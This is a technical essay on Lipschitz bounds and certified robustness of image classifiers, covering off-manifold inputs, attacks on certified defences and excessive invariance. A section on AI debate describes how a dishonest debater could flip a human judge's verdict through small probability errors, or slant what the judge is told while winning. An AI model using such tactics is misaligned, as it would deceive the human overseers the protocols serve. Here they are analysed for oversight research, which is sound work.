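For images, W₁ can be large even when nothing seems to have changed. Suppose a new camera raises every colour value by one step out of 255, which no viewer would notice. Each CIFAR-10 image moves by √3072/255, or 0.22, so W₁ is also 0.22, and the limit on the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.44. The network may still work well with the new camera, but the bound can't show that.

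Estimating W₁ from samples runs into the covering problem again. When inputs vary in many independent directions, even two samples from the same source look far apart, since few points in one have a close neighbour in the other. The error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, so halving it can take 2^d times as many samples. In practice, engineers would have to either assume a limit on the shift or measure it in a few well-chosen features in which the loss is Lipschitz.

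### Human judgement in AI debates

A Lipschitz condition also appears in research on how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person judges the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the judge examines at most one step of the argument.

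The debate protocol treats the disputed work as a computation of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, a step may ask whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. People disagree about such questions, so each has a probability of "yes" instead of a fixed answer. The first debater states a probability at each step. The second debater can object to one of these probabilities, and the judge then puts that question to many people and compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability.

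This comparison is never exact, and small errors can add up. Suppose a computation makes 100 queries and accepts a claim only if every answer is "yes". It always accepts if each answer is certain to be "yes", but only 0.99^100, or 37 percent, of the time if each answer has a 0.99 probability of being "yes". A dishonest debater could therefore reverse the result by overstating every probability by 0.01, which is too little for the judge to notice at any single step.

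To rule this out, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of "yes" changes by at most ε on every question, the probability that the whole computation accepts changes by at most K · ε. K is 100 for the computation with 100 questions, and 1 for a computation that picks one question at random and returns the answer. Any computation of T steps satisfies the assumption with K roughly equal to T, so the assumption is useful only if K is much smaller than T.

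The inequality resembles the one for classifiers, but the distance in it is between two ways of judging. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities on any question, with the input to the computation held fixed. K depends on how the argument combines the judgements, so a proven Lipschitz bound on the debaters' own networks would give no information about K.

The number of human answers needed for checking grows with the square of K, because the judge has to estimate the disputed probability to within about 1/K, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many answers. The published protocol sets d = 150K and collects 192 · d² · ln 100 answers, which is about 20 million for K = 1 and 2 billion for K = 10. Better constants might reduce these numbers, but they would still grow with the square of K. As computations get longer, the protocol saves human effort only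 if K grows more slowly than √T. If human answers were fixed instead of probabilistic, a constant number of questions would suffice and the Lipschitz condition would be unnecessary.

The protocol assumes K and does not check it. Later protocols deal with delicate arguments more directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) requires that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not decide the main claim. This condition is needed for usefulness but not for safety. If the only available argument for a true claim is too delicate, the protocol rejects the claim, but a false claim still loses on average. The condition is easy to get wrong. The paper's July 2026 version reports that an earlier definition, which used conditional instead of marginal probabilities, led to an error in the main theorem.

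In the debate protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent can check how sensitive each step is to errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers on a subject support it, and the first debater asserts that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it are listed wrongly, so an opponent who picks a paper from that list at random has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error. This is a sensitivity of ρ = 4. If the debater instead asserts that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and ρ is 50. The opponent can calculate ρ from the asserted answers and the rule that combines them, and the first debater loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit.

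Each paper may raise further questions, so the debate continues through d levels and exposes a false claim with a probability of at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is 1 in 1,024. Catching a false claim reliably therefore takes a few thousand repetitions of the debate, whereas five levels with 99 branches each would lead to about 9.5 billion final questions. The number of repetitions still grows exponentially with the number of levels. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it can access human judgement only by asking questions.

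All of these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) analyzes the K-Lipschitz protocol and proves that a correct verdict does not limit what else the debate conveys to the judge. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for instance, a debater can win with accurate evidence while choosing the pieces that also suggest neglected maintenance as the cause. The choices in any one round may be too slight to challenge, but their effect can build up over a long debate. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent slant across many rounds. This limits the strategy but gives the judge more work, and it does not guarantee that the debate conveys nothing beyond the verdict.

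## Inputs that never occur in practice

A global Lipschitz bound covers every possible input, and almost all of these never occur in practice. Choosing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image at random gives something like television static. Photographs occupy only a thin part of the input space. Researchers call this part the data manifold and describe all other inputs as off-manifold.

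People often conflate two complaints about inputs that never occur in practice. The first is that L might be much larger than photographs require, which would shrink every certified radius. The steepest spot in the whole input space determines L, and that spot may lie among images that nobody will ever send. The second is that a certificate seems to protect mainly against things that don't happen, because nearly all the images within a certified radius of a photograph are off-manifold.

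### Extending a score beyond the photographs

A score that changes slowly across photographs never has to be steep elsewhere. Suppose that f is L-Lipschitz on photographs alone, so that the scores of any two photographs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Define a new score for every possible image x:

g(x) = min over photographs p of (f(p) + L · ‖x − p‖)

This function is the upper McShane–Whitney extension of f from the photographs. It matches f on every photograph and has Lipschitz bound L on all inputs, so extending the bound to static does not require a larger L.

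If a classifier outputs ten scores, extending them one at a time could raise the Euclidean bound on the whole list by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Mojżesz Kirszbraun's 1934 theorem removes this factor when both inputs and outputs use the Euclidean norm.

Neural networks can compute such extensions. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, average the envelope's upper and lower limits, which gives the smallest worst-case error of any reconstruction from the records. A ReLU network can compute this average exactly if the distance between inputs is the sum of the absolute differences. The network's width grows with the number of records times the number of values in each input, a product of about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so the result shows that such a network exists but doesn't offer a practical way to build one.

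Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use a similar construction for classification. If images of opposite classes are always more than c apart, a classifier can give each image of one class a score of 1 and each image of the other a score of −1. The score returns to 0 linearly over a distance of c/2 around each image and is 0 everywhere else. The slope never exceeds 2/c, so each of these images has a certified radius of c/2. Static gets a score of 0 and has no effect on L.

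In CIFAR-10, 95 percent of the images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Some function with a global bound therefore certifies those images at a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the conventional 36/255. It would be a poor classifier, because it gives a score of 0 to any new photograph that is not close to one in the dataset. But it shows that, in principle, a bound can cover the whole input space without reducing the radius certified for the dataset's images. Leino and colleagues prove that global bounds can certify whatever local bounds can on any finite set of points, which supports the same conclusion.

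### Why early networks fell short

Real certificates in 2018 were far smaller than this. Huster's group trained a small ReLU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a penalty on the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Raising the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but soon only lowered accuracy. Extra layers helped a little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggested that the networks could not express the functions needed for stronger certificates.

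For example, the slope of the absolute value |x| is never more than 1, and a ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Under the l∞ norm, the layer that produces x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the layer that adds the results has a constant of 2, so the product bound is 2. Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a smaller product. Their theorem also implies that a zigzag with n turns and slopes of 1 and −1 needs a product of at least n + 1, so with nine turns the bound is at least ten times the true constant. Training for a small product therefore removes turns that the network may need to tell photographs apart.

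*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) avoids this by replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of numbers. Sorting keeps every number, whereas ReLU loses information by replacing negative numbers with zero. To compute |x|, one layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger number second, and the next layer subtracts the first number from the second and divides by √2 to get |x|. Every layer has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. With ReLU instead of GroupSort, layers with the same constants would give only |x|/2.

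Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function if the layers satisfy an l∞ constraint, but left the Euclidean case open. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a Euclidean version for networks that output a single score and use residual layers, which add a correction to their input. Later architectures therefore do not have the limit Huster's group found on what a tightly bounded network can express.

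The gap in certificates remains, even though Hu and colleagues set new records for certified robust accuracy. Every result in the earlier table is well below 95 percent, and at a radius of 1 or less instead of 2.29. The comparison with Huster's function is somewhat unfair, since that function only has to certify images it already contains, while a trained network has to classify new ones. The remaining gap is probably due to the difficulty of learning a rule that has large margins and also works on new photographs.

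In trained networks, steep spots elsewhere do make the global bound looser than it could be around a typical image. Leino's CIFAR-10 network had a proven bound of 15.8. The steepest slope found anywhere was 11.0, but the average close to the test images was only 3.7. For Tiny-ImageNet, the bound was 12.5 and the corresponding slopes were 5.9 and 0.8. A separate bound for each neighbourhood could therefore be several times smaller than the global one. The steepest spots are not necessarily at inputs that look like static, because a network can be steeper near some photographs than near the average one.

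### Attacks that leave the manifold

Critics of norm balls are right that most of the inputs in them never occur in practice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in only about 20 independent directions, out of 3,072. If so, a random change to a photograph has, on average, less than 1 percent of its squared length in those directions.

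Attacks mostly leave the manifold too. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) attributes this to how training shapes the boundary between classes. Training uses only photographs, so the boundary can settle close to the manifold, with shallow dimples that put each photograph on the correct side. A tiny step off the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary, while reaching the other class along the manifold takes a long one.

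To test the model, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Varying those numbers shows which directions stay on the manifold. They used 128 numbers for CIFAR-10, 16 for MNIST and 3,584 for ImageNet. They then measured how much of an ordinary attack's effect on the scores came from its component along the manifold, and how much larger an attack had to be when restricted to those directions.

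| Images | Manifold's share of all directions (%) | Share of the attack's effect along the manifold (%) | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0 | 8 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 2.4 | 2 | 5.7 times |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack moved the image by about 0.30 on average, and one restricted to the manifold moved it by 1.87. The restricted attacks also made changes a person could interpret, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird.

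These results are good evidence that attacks leave the manifold, but weaker evidence for dimples. If a network were equally steep in every direction, the share of the effect along the manifold would equal the manifold's share of directions, which is close to what Shamir and colleagues measured for both sets of photographs. An attack restricted to the manifold would have to go about 4.9 times as far on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 times as far on ImageNet, and the measured factors are close to these. So attacks may leave the manifold simply because far more directions lead off it than along it. The autoencoder also locates the manifold only roughly, since its CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the originals, 26 times the length of an ordinary attack.

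### Errors on the manifold

Excluding off-manifold inputs would solve the problem if networks failed only off the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points.

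The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, so with 95 percent confidence its error rate was below about 1.5 in ten million. An attack then searched for errors by moving each point only along its own sphere, so every point it tried was a legitimate input with a known correct answer. It found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

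Gilmer's group proved that in this setting even rare errors must be close to most points. If a model is correct on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With an error rate of 1 percent in 500 dimensions, that distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling this limit requires an error rate below about 1.7 in a million. The theorem applies to any model, regardless of training method.

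Errors are avoidable on this problem. The score ‖x‖ − 1.15 separates the spheres perfectly, is 1-Lipschitz, and gives every point on either sphere a certified radius of 0.15. A network that squares its hidden values, which suits this problem, also reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. But certificates at test points alone would not have revealed the ReLU network's errors, because the test points are more than 1 apart and balls of radius 0.15 around them leave almost all of the sphere uncovered.

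The spheres fill all but one of their 500 dimensions, while photographs may vary in only about 20 ways, and in 20 dimensions the same formula allows errors to be five times as far away. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7 percent error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone doesn't explain its weakness. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that real image classes violate the assumptions behind theorems of this kind, though the networks it tested still became more vulnerable as the resolution rose. The sphere example proves that errors can be rare, close by and on the manifold all at once, but it doesn't show how common such errors are among photographs.

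### Who or what chooses the inputs

Whether an off-manifold input matters depends on how inputs reach the network. If they all come from the same source as the test images and nobody tampers with them, off-manifold inputs almost never arrive. The ordinary error rate is then most of what the user needs to know, and the complaint about norm balls is largely right.

A faulty sensor can produce off-manifold images, but its errors aren't chosen to fool the network. If a score is roughly linear around an image, random noise changes it far less than an attack of the same length, typically by a factor of √n, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 55. A certificate against the worst direction is therefore much stronger than a user needs against mild noise. It may give no protection against a severe fault, such as a black frame, because the image has moved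 far outside the certified radius.

Off-manifold inputs are the easiest for an attacker to use. In Shamir's CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial perturbations were six times as long when they had to stay on the manifold. A guarantee that excluded off-manifold inputs would therefore not cover the attacks that prompted the research.

An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for inputs with a high score, can reach the same inputs even when nobody intends an attack. Salvatore and colleagues ran one on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. Their search started from static and reached scores of 0.6 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", but the resulting images still looked like static. The search reached equally high scores with a caption of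 random letters.

They also studied 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness. For an ordinary network, the images it assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. For the most robust networks, they vary in about 250, still far more than real photographs do. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a network's behaviour on static is connected with its robustness near photographs.

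A global bound is more useful against an optimiser than any collection of certificates at test images, because it holds at every input the optimiser could reach. It guarantees that raising a score by s requires moving the input by at least s/L. This may not restrict the optimiser much, since two random images of CIFAR-10 size are typically about 22.6 apart, and a bound with L = 1 therefore allows their scores to differ by more than 20.

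### Narrower guarantees

A Lipschitz bound proved on a restricted domain can sometimes be made global. For example, pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 are meaningless, so a program can clip them before they reach the network. Clipping never increases the distance between two images, so a bound proved for valid pixel values holds for all inputs to the clipped network. This helps with functions such as x², which has no Lipschitz bound on the whole number line but has a bound of 2 between 0 and 1. Attention layers also have finite bounds when their inputs are bounded.

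Restricting the proof to photographs is much harder, because nobody has a formula for which images are photographs. Replacing each input with the nearest photograph wouldn't work like clipping, because a tiny change to an image halfway between a cat picture and a dog picture can switch the replacement from one to the other. And a bound proved only for pairs of photographs would not apply to an attacked image that lies slightly outside the set of photographs.

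Local bounds avoid the need to define which inputs count as photographs. If the system computes a new bound around each input as it arrives, the certificate is valid for that input whether or not it is natural, and it doesn't matter how steep the function is elsewhere. This takes more computation. Leino's group compared their global method with BCP, which uses local bounds in training and certification. BCP took about 14 times as long to certify the CIFAR-10 test set. Although local bounds can be tighter, BCP also had a lower certified robust accuracy, 51.3 percent against 58.4, because the global bound gave training a better target. Leino's group suggests using slower local methods as a fallback for inputs that the global bound fails to certify.

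Another option is a detector that rejects unusual inputs before they reach the classifier. The safety claim then depends on the detector, which is usually another neural network with its own adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors in 2017. A detector that used Shamir's autoencoder to reject images far from their reconstructions would have to tolerate distances of around 7.88 to accept ordinary photographs, so it could easily miss an attack of length 0.30. Even a perfect detector would fail on Gilmer's spheres, because the misclassified points are legitimate inputs.

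The network built by Leino's group needs no detector, since it abstains whenever it can't certify its answer. The group writes that, ideally, it would abstain only on off-manifold inputs. But the construction doesn't ensure that it abstains on off-manifold inputs such as static. For example, if a two-class network's score is a linear function of the pixels with slope 1, the certified radius equals the size of the score, so the images furthest from the boundary have the largest certified radii. In these images, every colour value that affects the score is exactly 0 or 1, and they need not look like anything recognisable.

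## Distance between images and change of meaning

A certificate covers images within a certain distance of the original, but users care about images that show the same thing. These two sets match only if harmless changes stay within the certified radius and changes of meaning fall outside it. Neither condition holds for photographs under the usual norms.

### Harmless changes that cover large distances

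The unnoticeable brightening from the camera example adds one step out of 255 to every colour value, which moves a 32×32 image by 0.217. A certificate with the conventional radius of 36/255, or 0.141, doesn't cover this change. A 224×224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so the same brightening moves it by 1.52. This exceeds the larger of the two ImageNet radii in the results of Hu and colleagues, which is 1.

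| Change | Distance, 32×32 image | Distance, 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|
| All values rise by 1 step | 0.217 | 1.52 |
| All values rise by 25 steps | 5.43 | 38.0 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A vertical edge between black and white moves by one pixel | 9.80 | 25.9 |

In the last row, one column of pixels turns from black to white. Photographs have softer edges, but a shift still moves them far outside the usual radius. A one-pixel shift keeps a 32×32 image within 0.141 only if neighbouring colour values typically differ by less than about two thirds of a step, as in an almost blank image. Rotation has a similar effect, mostly far from the centre. Turning a 224×224 image by one degree moves its corners by 2.8 pixels.

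Under the l∞ norm, brightening the image by one step is a distance of 1/255, which is within the commonly used radii of 2/255 and 8/255. But moving the black-and-white edge by one pixel is a distance of 1, the largest possible between two valid images. As Brau and colleagues note, a certificate requires first choosing what "small" means, and every norm assigns a very large distance to some harmless changes.

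A change that a certificate doesn't cover may still leave the prediction the same, because the radius depends on the worst direction. Brightening, for example, may hardly affect the scores. Suppose a network first subtracts the average of all colour values from the image. This never increases the distance between two images, so a Lipschitz bound on the rest of the network still holds for the whole. Uniform brightening now has no effect on the scores, as long as no value has to be cut off at 1. With a certified radius of 0.141, the class is then guaranteed to stay the same under any such brightening combined with any other change of up to 0.141. But the designer had to choose the harmless change in advance, and the network can no longer use overall brightness to tell day from night.

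### Certified but wrong labels

An attacker can exploit changes that are large in the norm but hard to see. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for smooth changes, mostly lightening or darkening parts of the image, that would make a classifier give a wrong label and issue a large certificate for it.

They first attacked randomized smoothing, which is itself a Lipschitz method, as Brau and colleagues explain. If p is the share of an image's noisy copies that receive a given class and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse normal function applied to that share, has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ, whatever network is inside. With shares p₁ and p₂ for the two leading classes, the certified radius is

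(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

For σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90 percent to 10, the radius is 0.64.

| Images | Noise σ | Mean radius, ordinary images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

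The less restricted of Ghiasi and colleagues' two attacks found a wrong label for every image on which the classifier did not abstain. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii on average than ordinary images. On ImageNet, their average was larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. A smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier whose training included adversarial examples fared little better, with mean radii of 0.60 for ordinary images and 0.65 for attacked ones.

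They also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which computes bounds layer by layer and trains the network to keep them tight. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, the smaller networks certified correct labels for 27.9 percent of ordinary images and wrong labels for 33.1 percent of attacked images. For the larger networks at 2/255, the shares were 46.1 and 50.2 percent.

Like the certificate for the altered cat photograph, all of these certificates are valid, because they concern only further changes to the attacked image. But the experiment rules out choosing that radius by estimating how large a change people would fail to notice, because people can overlook changes many times larger than any radius certified for current networks.

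### Small changes that alter the class

A certified radius can also be too large. Under the l∞ norm, a ball of radius 0.5 around any image includes the plain mid-grey image, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and mid-grey is 0.5. A classifier with a certified radius of 0.5 at every image would therefore have to give all images the same class as plain grey.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that real certificates become wrong well before that point. They used MNIST's handwritten digits because MNIST was the only image task on which networks had become robust over large distances. A program altered 100 test digits to look like other digits while staying within a set distance of the originals. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.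 Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Altered by | New label according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21 |
| 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26 |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37 |
| 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88 |
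| about 25 pixels, by any amount | program | 55 |

The labels were reliable. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 percent agreed on the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which had a proven accuracy of 87 percent on the MNIST test set against any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits the program had altered within this limit, the network's answer matched the original label 96 percent of the time but people's label only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's label 12 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it defines accuracy as agreement with the original label, even when the change has turned the image into a different digit.

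They call this failure excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives a simple example. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so if a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black, most changes of up to 0.4 disappear before they reach the network. But a new stroke drawn at brightness 0.4 disappears too, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

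Ordinary test results don't reveal the problem, because a dataset may contain robust clues that don't define the class. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Noise of up to 0.4 per pixel does not destroy this clue, though it is a poor guide to whether a shape is an 8 in general. Tramèr and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which one feature defines the class and a second agrees with it in nearly all the collected data. The second feature is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only its sign withstands changes of up to 0.99 and has nearly perfect certified robust accuracy at that size, because it relies on the wrong feature. The defining feature is 0.5 or −0.5, so an attacker can reverse it with a change just above 0.5, and the classifier then keeps its old answer every time, even though that answer is now wrong.

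Robust networks did worse than ordinary ones on the altered digits. Among digits whose most common human label had changed at a limit of 0.4, an undefended network gave the new label in 51 percent of cases. Binary-ABS, which kept its original answer on 60 percent of test digits under ordinary attacks of that size, gave the new label in 8 percent. In a series of networks, those trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often. These comparisons rest on a few dozen images, but the direction was consistent. Rotating and shifting the digits during training improved agreement with people, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

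For photographs, the same failure would require much larger radii than current networks can certify. In two ImageNet examples from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moved the image by 19 in the Euclidean norm, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry moved it by 22. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. Brightening every pixel of a 224×224 image by 13/255 moves it by 19.8, more than replacing the goldfinch did. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which l∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of up to 5.4, about 38 times the conventional radius. Excessive invariance is therefore unlikely to affect the certificates that Hu and colleagues report, but it limits how far such radii can usefully grow.

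### Why no radius fits

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true classes if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class. If this fails at x, some image of the same class is farther from x than ε*, the distance from x to the nearest image of another class. A certificate with a radius below ε* doesn't cover that same-class image, so the classifier may still get it wrong, while a radius above ε* guarantees that the classifier gets the nearest image of the other class wrong.

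In CIFAR-10, one photograph in twenty has a photograph of another class within a Euclidean distance of 4.58, according to measurements by Huster and colleagues. Brightening one of these photographs by 22 steps, less than a tenth of the full range, moves it by 4.78. Any Euclidean ball centered on the original that includes the brightened copy therefore also includes the photograph of the other class.

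A better distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying perfectly. Given an aligned distance, one could take a single example of each class and assign every new image to the class of the nearest example. This would always be right, because the example of the correct class is always the closest. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between images of the same class and 1 between all others.

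This theorem shows only that a ball can't include every harmless change without also including harmful ones. It doesn't imply that certification must damage a classifier, though it is sometimes read that way. A perfect classifier keeps its answer up to distance ε* from x and changes it there, so certifying it up to ε* doesn't make it less accurate. The claim that training for robustness makes networks ignore real differences is based on the MNIST experiments, where the effect appeared even in networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 per pixel. Those networks were trained on simulated attacks rather than with a Lipschitz constraint, and nobody has shown that networks built to be 1-Lipschitz behave the same way on photographs.

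### The defence of norm balls

Mangal and colleagues defend certification, including guarantees against attackers who stay within ε. They knew that critics considered norm balls too narrow, because real attackers are not confined to a ball, and too wide, because few attackers can control every pixel independently. They mainly reply that robustness inside small balls is a minimum requirement. This reply succeeds because if two photographs differ by 0.141 and look identical, a classifier that gives them different labels is wrong about at least one of them. The same reply can't support large radii, where the images may belong to different classes.

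They also argue that robustness is necessary for conceptual soundness, meaning that a model relies on features that people would accept as reasons. Their example of an unsound model is a classifier that recognises dogs by the tennis balls next to them. If a meaningless pattern of tiny changes alters a prediction, the model must be relying on some feature that people would not accept, so a model with adversarial examples isn't conceptually sound. This is right, but a robust model isn't necessarily conceptually sound either. A tennis ball is a large, clear object, so a classifier could rely on it and still have large certified radii, just as an MNIST network can when it relies on the number of bright pixels.

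Another argument is that nobody can specify similarity of meaning in general, so a formal guarantee needs something simpler. Using a second network to judge similarity wouldn't help, they write, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. The theorem about aligned distances supports the first claim, and experiments support the second. But the difficulty of defining meaning doesn't make a norm ball a good substitute for it, and people can still specify particular changes, such as rotations of up to five degrees.

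Mangal and colleagues anticipated this reply when they called norm balls the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. Researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and put the norm ball around the angle instead of the pixels. Recent certificates do this, which supports the argument as a claim about methods. Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that training for robustness in a norm ball improves robustness to other changes, but Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which such training made networks less robust to other small changes.

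Certification ends the "cat-and-mouse game", in which each new defence is broken by a new attack, but only for attacks within the certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues went outside the radius, where the proof does not apply. Tramèr and colleagues stayed inside it but changed what the image showed. The theorem that uses certified robust accuracy to limit the damage from an attack assumes that the true class stays the same within ε. At 0.4 per pixel on MNIST that assumption is false, so the proven 87 percent is not a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

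Lastly, Mangal and colleagues reply to researchers who derived a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from artificial data with overlapping classes. They argue that robustness makes no sense for such data, because two nearly identical inputs may truly belong to different classes. If all classes are at least 2ε apart, a function like the one Huster's group constructed is perfectly accurate and certifies every natural input at radius ε. This refutes the claim that a trade-off is inevitable at small radii. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training can find the function. The networks of Hu and colleagues still lose accuracy when trained for the larger radius. The argument is also consistent with the trade-off that Tramèr's group proved, which begins where ε is large enough to reach another class.

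They also list benefits outside security, including better transfer to new tasks and predictions that are easier to interpret. These benefits are good reasons to train robust networks, but they don't strengthen what any certificate proves.

### Certificates for rotation and camera movement

A global Lipschitz bound can give a guarantee about shifts or rotations if we calculate how far each one moves the image, but the guarantee is usually too weak to use. In the 32×32 image with a black-and-white edge, a shift by a fraction s of a pixel, computed by blending neighbouring pixels, moves the image by 9.8 · s. A radius of 0.141 therefore covers shifts of up to 0.014 pixels. A ball large enough for realistic shifts would also contain a vast number of images that no shift can produce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives this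 as the reason norm balls are too loose for such changes.

It works better to describe the possible images directly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, do this for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. For rotations, the user specifies an image and a range of angles, and the value of each pixel becomes a function of the angle. The method samples some angles and fits a straight line below the sampled values. Between samples, the true value may dip below the line. But a Lipschitz bound limits how fast the gap between the value and the line can shrink as the angle changes:

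smallest gap in an interval ≥ gap at its midpoint − K · (half the interval's width)

Here K is the Lipschitz bound of the gap with respect to the angle. If the right-hand side is negative anywhere, the method lowers the line by that amount. It finds an upper line in the same way. Every rotated version of the image then lies between the lines, and a separate verifier checks whether the network classifies everything between them correctly.

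The same covering argument is impossible for the set of all CIFAR-10 images, because each image has 3,072 values. Here the search covers only the rotation angle, so a modest number of samples is enough. The Lipschitz bound applies to the rotation, and the network needs no global bound. Cohen and colleagues replaced the iterative search in an earlier method with formulas that suit graphics processors, which made the calculation up to 526 times faster. They intend the method for detecting runways when aircraft land.

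The new assumption is that real changes match the calculated ones. The method certifies digital rotations of one stored photograph, within a fixed range of angles and with a particular rule for blending pixels. But a camera that physically turns records new light, and its picture may include objects that were outside the original frame.

Durand and colleagues came closer to modelling real camera movement. When a camera moves relative to a flat object such as a road sign, one view maps to the other by a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight but allows for perspective. They derived each pixel's value as a function of the camera's position and orientation, and bounded it with straight lines as above. Perspective involves dividing by depth, so the Lipschitz bound becomes infinite if a permitted movement brings the depth to zero. Using this method, they found that several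 standard test networks and a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible were vulnerable to camera movement.

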